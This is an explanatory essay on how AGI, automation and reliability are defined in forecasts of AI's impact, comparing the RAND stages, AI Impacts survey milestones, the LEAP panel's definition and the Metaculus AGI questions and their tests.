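# Defining AGI, automation and reliability in forecasts of AI's impact

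## What a forecast needs before it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, but the term has no agreed definition. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists several. The first, from 1997, describes machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions are based on paid work, profits or the growth of the world economy. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and of what AI will do to jobs and output, depend on which definition the forecaster has in mind. Forecasts that use words such as "automation" and "reliable" have the same problem.

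A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar pair of forecasts to make this point. AI researchers usually forecast when a system will be able to do something, while economists usually forecast a change in the economy. The 2030 forecast could come true inside a single company, with a system that no customer has yet used, and employment figures could then stay flat for another fifteen years. Either forecast could also be wrong without making the other wrong.

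### Capability, deployment and impact

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from laboratory to economy into three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has a given ability, probably within the firm that developed it. Operational deployment begins when that ability is part of widely used products or ways of working. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

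The stages differ in how well outsiders can observe them. Capability is the hardest to observe, because developers may keep a system private and because laboratory tests measure narrow skills better than broad competence. Transformation shows up in public statistics, but late. Some governments and researchers therefore prefer an earlier marker, the amount of computing used to train a system, which officials can count. Sarma and colleagues think this measure is too crude to be a separate stage, because the same amount of computing can produce systems of different ability and a developer can stay just under any threshold.

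The length of the gaps between stages needs its own forecast. The usual precedent is electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. If AI followed the same timetable and employers began adopting an AGI system in 2030, the gains would arrive between 2050 and 2070, and the economist's forecast of 2045 would be too early.

Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will repeat this lag. Software reaches customers over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help with its own introduction by adapting to each workplace and solving problems that slow its adoption. People who expect slow change answer that a better measure than sign-ups is how deeply firms rebuild their work around a technology, which takes time because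 of regulation, liability, reorganisation and the lack of robots. The evidence the RAND report cites is consistent with both views. Danish labour-market data showed minimal effects up to early 2024, as one would expect if AI were spreading slowly or if a large but delayed change were in its opening years. The data also stop before the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

A forecaster has to say which stage a date refers to. That removes one source of false disagreement, though people who share a definition and data still reach different conclusions.

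### The clarity test and explication

Operationalising a forecast means replacing its vague terms with a criterion that observers could check and agree on. Forecasters call the written version the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the forecast came true.

Decision analysis, the discipline of structuring choices under uncertainty, has a simple check for whether a term is clear enough to use. Ronald Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, wrote that this "clarity test" ensures that "we know what we are talking about". The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who has read every future newspaper and knows every future measurement, but has no judgment of her own. An event is defined clearly enough if she can say whether it happened without asking what the question means. She could say whether the official American unemployment rate for December 2030, as first published, was above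 6 per cent. But if asked whether AI could do most work by then, even knowing what every system did with every task it ever received, she would have to ask which work is meant and what counts as doing it.

A question about the first stage, capability, may pass the test even if the public could never confirm the answer, because a clairvoyant can see inside a company's private servers. Practical resolution criteria therefore name a source as well as an event.

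The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more general account of this task, which he called explication. It means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates it with the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto failed to qualify. It lost its status because astronomers had chosen a more exact concept, not because a new discovery about Pluto had settled the matter.

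Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful (useful for stating laws and theories) and, other things equal, simple. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, these are matters of degree, and similarity can be sacrificed for usefulness. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. There is also no single correct replacement, and several can coexist for different purposes.

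*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the best definition of AGI depends on its use. A forecaster does best with a definition tied to measurable trends. A regulator who wants safeguards in place early may prefer one that gives some false alarms. If a contract or law attaches consequences to the arrival of AGI, the definition has to give a yes-or-no answer that independent judges would accept. A definition that suits one of these users can be a poor one for the others, so it is more useful to ask what someone needs the term for than what AGI really means.

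### The choices inside "most work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more concrete than "human-level intelligence", but Aguilera Briones finds that it leaves open the boundaries of occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time. Any forecast that AI "can do most work" involves at least nine choices.

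- Which tasks? METR counts only non-physical work, but includes complex projects that last months. A forecaster who counts physical work as well has to predict progress in robotics.
- Compared with which humans? Published definitions use the typical worker, the well-educated adult and the best professional in the field.
- What share, and of what? Take an economy with ten occupations in which AI can do six, and suppose those six employ a fifth of the workforce. AI can then do most occupations and a small minority of the work.
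- At what cost? Some surveys of AI researchers require machines to be cheaper than workers. Without such a condition, a system that spends $10,000 on a $50 task still qualifies.
- How reliably? Success on one attempt in two may be impressive in a demonstration and useless in a payroll department.
- With how much supervision? A person may write the instructions, check the result, or step in whenever the system goes wrong, and each adds human labour back into the task.
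- Possible, or actually adopted? Some forecasters ask when AI could automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not any employer does so. Aguilera Briones points out that feasibility of this kind is hard to establish until somebody tries it at scale.
- Measured against which year's economy? People move to new work as machines take over the old, so without a fixed year "most work" drifts towards whatever machines cannot yet do. Measured against the jobs of 1900, ordinary machinery may have passed the mark already.
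- Judged by whom? A company, a panel of experts and a court could look at the same system and disagree. It also matters who may revise the criterion later. An author with money at stake does not make a criterion false, but the public has reason to distrust a safety standard that the regulated firm wrote for itself.

Aguilera Briones shows that the verdict on an AGI claim can depend heavily on the comparison chosen. He took a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim can pass if a high score on a selected set of tasks is enough. It fails if a system has to match the same well-educated adult across the whole range of human cognitive abilities, because the models of the time had severe gaps, notably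 in long-term memory. Under the economic definition, he could not reach a verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour on a large scale. He did all the scoring himself and has asked for independent tests, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. It describes older models, but the verdict would still depend on the definition with newer ones.

### From a vague sentence to a question

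The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is one checkable version of the forecast "By 2030 AI will be able to do most office work." The right-hand column names the choice each part settles.

| The question, piece by piece | The choice it settles |
|---|---|
| Researchers draw 300 tasks at random from those that office staff in the United States do at a computer, | which tasks |
| giving each task a chance of selection in proportion to the wages employers paid for it in 2025. | which year's economy |
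| They give every task ten times to an AI system that any business could buy on 31 December 2030, | possible, whether or not employers have adopted it |
| with the files and written instructions a new employee would get, and no help afterwards. | how much supervision |
| An attempt succeeds if the work is at least as good as that of a typical person with three years in the occupation, | compared with which humans |
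| and if it costs no more than that person's wages for the task, including the cost of checking it. | at what cost |
| The AI system passes a task if at least nine of its ten attempts succeed. | how reliably |
| Three practitioners, chosen by a body with no stake in an AI company, grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. | judged by whom |
| Does the AI system pass more than 150 of the 300 tasks? | what share |

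A clairvoyant could almost answer this question. A deadline for running the trial, and a rule that the question is void if nobody runs it, would help human forecasters. The question is deliberately about the count in the trial, not the true share in the whole economy. With 300 tasks, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a true share of 52 per cent could easily produce a count below half.

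Each row could have been defined differently, and some of the alternatives would change the forecast a lot. Lowering the pass mark from nine attempts in ten to five would bring the date forward, while replacing the typical worker with the best in the profession would push it back. Changing the row about adoption would have the largest effect. If the question were whether AI does more than half of this work in practice, as employers report it in a national survey, a forecaster might reasonably lower the probability from 70 per cent to 10 per cent without changing their view of how fast AI will improve. The computer scientist and the economist were divided by the same difference between questions. A third version, about whether the number of office staff has fallen by a fifth since 2025, would need another estimate, because firms could respond to cheaper office work by doing more of it.

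### Precise and still wrong

Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a 2021 paper for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes three kinds of flawed question, which it calls uncompelling, ambiguous and misaligned. An uncompelling question is too dull or unimportant for forecasters to spend time on. An ambiguous question leaves people unsure what would settle it. For example, in 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, they could not agree on what "restaurant", "regularly" or "sell" covered. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first served its meat free. They brought in an arbiter, who made a ruling but was not certain it was correct.

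A misaligned question is clear but about the wrong thing. Gil's example is a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment on what it regarded as intelligence, so the exchange settled the contract as "no". Anyone who later read the result without the rules would have wrongly concluded that North Korea had not launched a missile by that date.

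A measure must also capture what it is supposed to capture, a quality that test designers call validity. A precise measure can still lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted standard tests of human cognitive ability for machines and scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent of AGI and GPT-5, a model from 2025, at 57 per cent. Other people can repeat the procedure, but Aguilera Briones notes that a century of use on humans does not establish that the same test items measure the same ability in a machine. The office-work trial above has a different weakness. A system could pass 200 separate tasks and still be unable to do a single office job, because a job also includes deciding which task to do next and remembering what a client wanted last spring.

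Strawson made a related complaint against Carnap, that to replace an everyday concept with an exact one is to "change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing of value is lost when they disappear. That may be fair for some old puzzles, but it is a weaker defence for forecasts about work, because a bookkeeper who asks whether AI will take her job has a real question that a benchmark score may not answer.

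Publishing a criterion can make it less reliable. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Developers can train on the published tasks, and scores then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms must also narrow "AGI" to something verifiable. This probably creates a milder bias toward earlier dates than broader definitions would give, because a narrower target is easier to hit.

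One remedy is to leave the wording a little loose and let a trusted arbiter follow the spirit of the question, but forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer to ask several questions at once. They describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which questions that resolve cleanly and soon are often of doubtful importance, while the important ones may take decades to resolve or never resolve. For a scenario in which AI badly disrupts white-collar employment by 2040, they used three early warning signs that experts had picked, looking for signs closely related to the outcome but only weakly related to one another.

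They also propose a number for how informative a short-term question is. Take an early event A and a later outcome X. Collect forecasts of X on the assumption that A happens, and again on the assumption that it does not. Then

evidence ratio = (gap between the two average forecasts) ÷ (average spread among forecasters within each case),

with a small constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. In their made-up example, A is an AI system scoring over 70 per cent on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is world economic growth above 15 per cent a year by 2045. Forecasters give X a 45 per cent chance if A happens and 10 per cent if it does not. With a typical spread of ten percentage points the ratio would be about 3.5. If A is a Boston Red Sox win in the 2030 World Series, both averages are 15 per cent and the ratio is zero. The ratio rewards questions that would change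 forecasters' minds, which is useful. But it measures what Karger and colleagues' forecasters believe about the link between a programming test and economic growth, and they could all be wrong about that link in the same direction.

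## Expert surveys and the meaning of human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about when machines will outperform people at their work. The latest published results are from the 2023 survey. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

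Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116, which is 69 years later, although most readers would take the two forecasts to mean the same thing.

### The respondents and the two questions

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them (about 15 per cent) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports their answers, together with those of 738 researchers from a smaller survey in 2022.

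AI Impacts paid participants and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. The sample was still slightly skewed, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level machines sooner. A fully representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

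One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour, the point at which it would be possible to build machines for every occupation that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than the people who do it now. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

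Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent. People usually call these dates medians, although they are not the median researcher's answers.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
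| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but respondents also had a much clearer idea of what they were forecasting.

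### Five explanations for the gap

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, and perhaps a little earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet in all three surveys, respondents predicted that full automation would come more than sixty years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues call this result surprising and say they do not know what explains it.

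Respondents may have thought of a job as more than its tasks. A researcher who reads "every task" may picture separate, well-specified assignments, while "occupation" suggests years of deciding what to do next, dealing with colleagues and answering for mistakes. The definitions give little support for this distinction, since deciding what to do next is also a task, and AI Impacts' definition of full automation calls the whole occupation "the task". But people do not always answer the literal question, so the distinction may still have influenced their answers.

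The order of the questions could also matter. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Having given that job a late date, they could hardly give an earlier one for all jobs together. Respondents asked about HLMI did not answer these preliminary questions first. Omitting the questions for half the respondents in a survey would show how much they affect estimates for full automation. It would not show which estimates are better, because thinking about hard cases could correct a hasty estimate or make the problem look harder than it is.

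The HLMI question also told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the full automation question did not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and published the answers by question, which makes it possible to check how much this difference could explain. Among respondents who estimated the chance of each milestone within ten years, the average was 18 per cent for HLMI and 6 per cent for full automation. The missing assumption could account for the whole gap only if these respondents believed there was about a two-in-three chance of a disaster halting progress within a decade. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

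The form of the answer made a large difference to the dates, but it cannot explain the gap between HLMI and full automation either. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For HLMI, those who supplied years reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years, and those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight for both milestones, which means the form does not favour either milestone. The gap also appears within each group. Among people who supplied years, the median for a 50 per cent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for full automation.

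In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mentioned two further possibilities, based on their experience of testing the questions, that the journal version leaves out. Respondents might have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. They might also have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, "contrary to the question wording".

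The first of these fits poorly with the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last. The largest groups of answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), while management had 49. Some of this work is physical, but respondents do not seem to have seen robotics as the main obstacle. A misreading about adoption could more easily add decades to a forecast, though we cannot tell from the answers how many people made it.

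Adamczewski found that opinion on full automation splits into two camps. When asked about 2080 or 2100, one large group gave answers that imply a probability near zero, and another gave answers that imply a probability near one. The published date of 2116 is therefore roughly when the average across two opposed groups reaches 50%, and few respondents may have believed in that date themselves. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they are less sharply split. We would expect this pattern if some respondents took full automation literally and others imagined a world without human jobs, but real disagreement about the technology could also produce it.

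In the same survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The method assumes steady progress and covers one area at a time, so it is weak evidence of when the last occupation would be automated.

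### One headline date, or two

Adamczewski thinks the two questions are similar enough to treat as different wordings of one. When he pools the answers with equal weight, the median respondent gives a 20 per cent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50 per cent chance by 2073 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. He does it mainly because he thinks people will remember a single number and, if given two, will choose the one that suits them.

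One objection to the pooled date of 2073 is that it answers neither question. If the milestones differ, the date belongs to no definite event. If they are the same, changing a noun in the question shifts respondents' forecasts by half a century, and Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He replies that the published results already combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, although those differ by a factor of two. That shows the existing practice is inconsistent, but it does not make the pooled date easier to interpret. Readers who need to know what researchers think will happen can learn more from the two dates and their wording than from a compromise between them.

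In AI Impacts' account of its methods, Grace makes a modest case for the surveys. She argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She advises treating the dates as rough estimates that call for closer study, and warns against acting on the exact numbers.

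### How the definitions change in quotation

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This small sample suggests that the HLMI date, 2047, has become known as the researchers' forecast, while the full automation date, 2116, is rarely mentioned.

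When people do quote the later date, they may attach a different meaning to it. Sarma and colleagues write in their RAND report that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but both of the survey's definitions tell respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspected the same misreading among their respondents. The RAND report discloses that language models did the main drafting and researchers checked it, but if that suspicion is right, people are prone to the same mistake.

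The error matters because the RAND report separates capability from deployment. A reader who accepts its description would treat HLMI as capability and full automation as deployment, and conclude that AI researchers expect a 69-year delay between building a machine that can do all work and using it in the economy. Neither question asked about such a delay. The description makes a puzzling inconsistency in the answers look like a sensible forecast of slow adoption.

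The meaning of HLMI has also changed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later definitions required machines to do every task better than human workers, and AI Impacts added that they must also do so more cheaply. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, and respondents to the 2023 survey put it at 2047. Comparing only the names and dates would miss that the later milestone is much harder. Similar dates for a harder milestone suggest that experts' expectations had moved earlier, although the two surveys questioned different people.

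Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey changed the definition again. AI Impacts warned in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that this made much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own. A member of the 2019 team replied in a comment on the forum post *2022 AI expert survey results* that people who had also answered in 2016 received the original question unchanged. Only those people's answers allow a fair comparison over time.

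### The expert panel's definition of AGI, clause by clause

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent forecasts. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI is much more detailed than either of AI Impacts' milestones, and each clause makes the target easier or harder to reach.

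This definition requires AGI to be "commercially available", so a system that a laboratory keeps for its own use does not count, however capable it is. A system on sale counts even if no customer buys it. The definition therefore requires slightly more than capability but far less than widespread use.

The system has to outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee", someone better than nine in ten people in the occupation. An employer may be content with average work, so AI could disrupt an occupation well before it meets this standard.

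The system has to meet the standard in "every primarily non-physical occupation". Leaving out physical work makes the target easier, but requiring success in every other occupation makes it much harder. Suppose there are 300 such occupations and a system has a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each. If the results were independent, its chance of meeting the standard in all 300 would be only 5 per cent. They would not be independent, because a system good enough for accountancy is probably good at auditing too, but a single difficult occupation could still delay AGI by years.

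Within each occupation, the system has to be better at at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The definition does not specify how to count these tasks. A family lawyer's work might consist of twenty kinds of task, with a system better at eighteen of them. The other two, arguing in court and calming distressed clients, might take up half the lawyer's week. The system would meet the threshold if each kind of task counted equally, but not if tasks were weighted by time.

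The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as professionals improve with the help of AI. Otherwise, a system in 2040 might have to beat lawyers who were using an equally good system. However, someone will have to establish how well a 90th-percentile lawyer worked in 2025, and few occupations have the records needed to do this.

Finally, the panel's definition of AGI allows inference, meaning running the finished system, to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. A system that cost $900 to run for legal work a person would do for $200 could count as AGI for the panel but not as HLMI. Firms might pay that much for speed or quality, but not to save money. The fivefold limit also leaves out the cost of having a person check the results.

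The definition leaves open two of the choices involved in any forecast about "most work". It does not specify a success rate, so it is unclear how often the system must outperform the professional on a given task. It also does not rule out human help, whereas AI Impacts requires machines to be "unaided".

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | every task | every occupation | 90 per cent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
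| Human standard | human workers | human workers | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | less than a worker | less than a worker | up to five times a worker |
| Availability | feasible | feasible | on sale |
| Even odds by | 2047 | 2116 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

### What the year 2050 refers to

The panel's median forecast of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption, the experts' forecast gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and had a slightly earlier median year, 2047.

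Removing the condition gives a later date. A person who held exactly the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. Their overall chance would reach 50 per cent when the conditional chance reached 62.5 per cent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the unconditional date in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the medians of separate answers need not describe any one panelist, but it means the experts' 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 can't be compared directly as dates three years apart. The superforecasters' 2047 matches the HLMI date only by coincidence, because it refers to a different milestone and carries the same condition as the experts' 2050.

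Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that a system had met the definition, rather than when one would meet it. This makes the question answerable, since nobody is likely to test a system in every occupation against the professionals of 2025. It also makes each forecast depend on how the panelist expects others to judge. A panelist who expects such a system in 2035, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2040. Another may expect the panel to be impressed too early and give a date before the system qualifies. The panel, or a successor, also has to exist long enough to vote.

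Answers to questions about what the panel will say are easy to misreport. In 2025, commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the project, objected that the institute had presented one such answer, about a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, as a plain probability. The institute changed its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose that scenario. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but only of a majority view on the panel. The heading over the 2026 results still omits the vote and states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050.

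A footnote in the same article defines the arrival of AGI differently, as the first year that a commercial system does better than "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter about people, because the system has to beat the best instead of the 90th percentile. A translation system better than 95 per cent of translators would meet the main definition's standard for that occupation but miss the footnote's. The footnote is looser about coverage, because a system could fail completely in one small occupation and still handle the vast majority of tasks. It also has no cost limit. Anyone who quoted the footnote with the date of 2050 would therefore be attaching the forecast to a different event.

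The panel's other answers suggest that at least some of its experts expect AI to transform society before any system is better than nine in ten professionals in every office occupation, as this definition of AGI requires. The panel rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking of inventions devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank higher still, with the rise of humans, for a total of 35 per cent. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance that a majority of the panel will agree it exists by 2039. The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

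Recent experience suggests that such dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it by more. These errors do not directly imply an earlier date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a separate survey, in which people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate in predicting what AI would achieve in 2025. Their accuracy over that one year therefore did not show which group was right about HLMI.

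## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public forecast events and see the combined result. Its AGI questions list tests that a system must pass, whereas the LEAP panel decides for itself whether a system qualifies. People quote the dates from two Metaculus questions, both opened in 2020, as the platform's forecast for AGI. One is about "weakly general" AI and the other, with harder tests, is about "general" AI. On 26 October 2026, the median date was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, and both questions were still open.

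Forecasters on Metaculus spread probability over a range of dates instead of naming one. The site combines their answers, about 1,800 for the weak question and 1,900 for the strong one, and publishes the dates by which the combined probability reaches 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

### Two lists of tests

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. Our World in Data has a copy of the full text from 2023, titled *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). Seven months after Anthony's question opened, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set four harder tests, which only some people need to be able to pass. The prediction site Manifold has a copy of these criteria under the same title.

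| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90 per cent on Winograd schemas | 90 per cent on average across many academic subjects, and at least 75 per cent in each |
| Mathematics and coding | 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems, counting one answer per problem |
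| Play and manual work | all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by understanding the situation. In "The key would not go into the lock because it was too big", "it" means the key, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the lock. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game from the 1980s in which a player can explore for a long time without scoring any points.

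Both questions require one unified system to pass all four tests. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement excludes a set of separate specialised programs merely grouped under one name.

A public demonstration can settle either question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. The statement has to be about these criteria, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would not be enough. If people dispute whether a system qualifies for the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. For the strong question, such a committee can settle the matter by vote even without a demonstration or a statement.

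### Which tests AI systems have passed

Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weak tests as met: the Winograd schemas by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. Only the Atari game remained. The report advises checking each claim against the original evaluation. Even if all three are right, Mollick's count combines the results of three models, while the question requires a single model to pass all four tests. This matters little for the Winograd schemas and school mathematics, because later models are much stronger than GPT-4 at both.

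For the SAT test, the 2023 text of the question requires that the system have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than that, and developers seldom publish their training data, so an outsider could not check. Later copies of the question leave this clause out. With the clause, the strongest models of 2023 could fail the test even if their exam scores were high enough.

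The game is harder for AI systems than its age suggests. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new exploration method with an established one, Go-Explore, over 50 paired runs of each. Both methods found all 24 rooms of the first level in about 60 per cent of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. The question allows 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second. The typical successful run took nearly twice that.

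An agent can also play the game well without meeting this test. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) describe an agent called Wayfarer that learns reusable skills, such as crossing a room, from the images on the screen. Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, it achieved the best results on hard Atari games, with some of its largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But a player can finish the first level without visiting all 24 of its rooms, so a high score or a completed level does not show that the agent has explored them all. Wayfarer is also a specialised game player that would not be expected to pass the SAT, so it could not settle the question even if it explored every room.

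The strong question's test on academic subjects is the closest to being met. It uses a set of questions known as MMLU, on which leading models have averaged above 90 per cent since about 2024. Developers usually publish the average, but the version of the strong question copied by Manifold also sets a minimum score for every subject. A system with an excellent average would fail if weak knowledge or errors in the answer key put it below the minimum in one subject.

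The coding test uses APPS, a 2021 collection of programming problems. Models now do much harder programming, and developers mostly report scores on newer tests. A current model might well solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems at the first attempt, but its developer has little reason to run the test and publish the result.

The model car is a different case because the ability itself is in doubt. The question names a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, and assembling it would mean handling many small parts in the right order. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' strengths carry over to the physical world by giving several models control of simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Steering a robot that can already walk is much easier than fitting a small part into place, so success at steering is little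 evidence that a model could assemble the car.

### How hard the Loebner test is

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest that ended without ever awarding its silver medal. Its last final with judges took place in 2018. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, four judges each questioned every program once, alongside a human, for 25 minutes. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges.

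Chance plays a large part in a contest this small. If a program fools each judge with probability *p*, and the judges decide independently, its chance of fooling at least two of the four is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

Even a perfect imitation of a person would win silver only 69 per cent of the time, because each judge would be guessing and *p* would be one half. The weak question requires a system that can "reliably" pass, so whoever resolves the question would have to decide how many contests to run and how many wins to expect.

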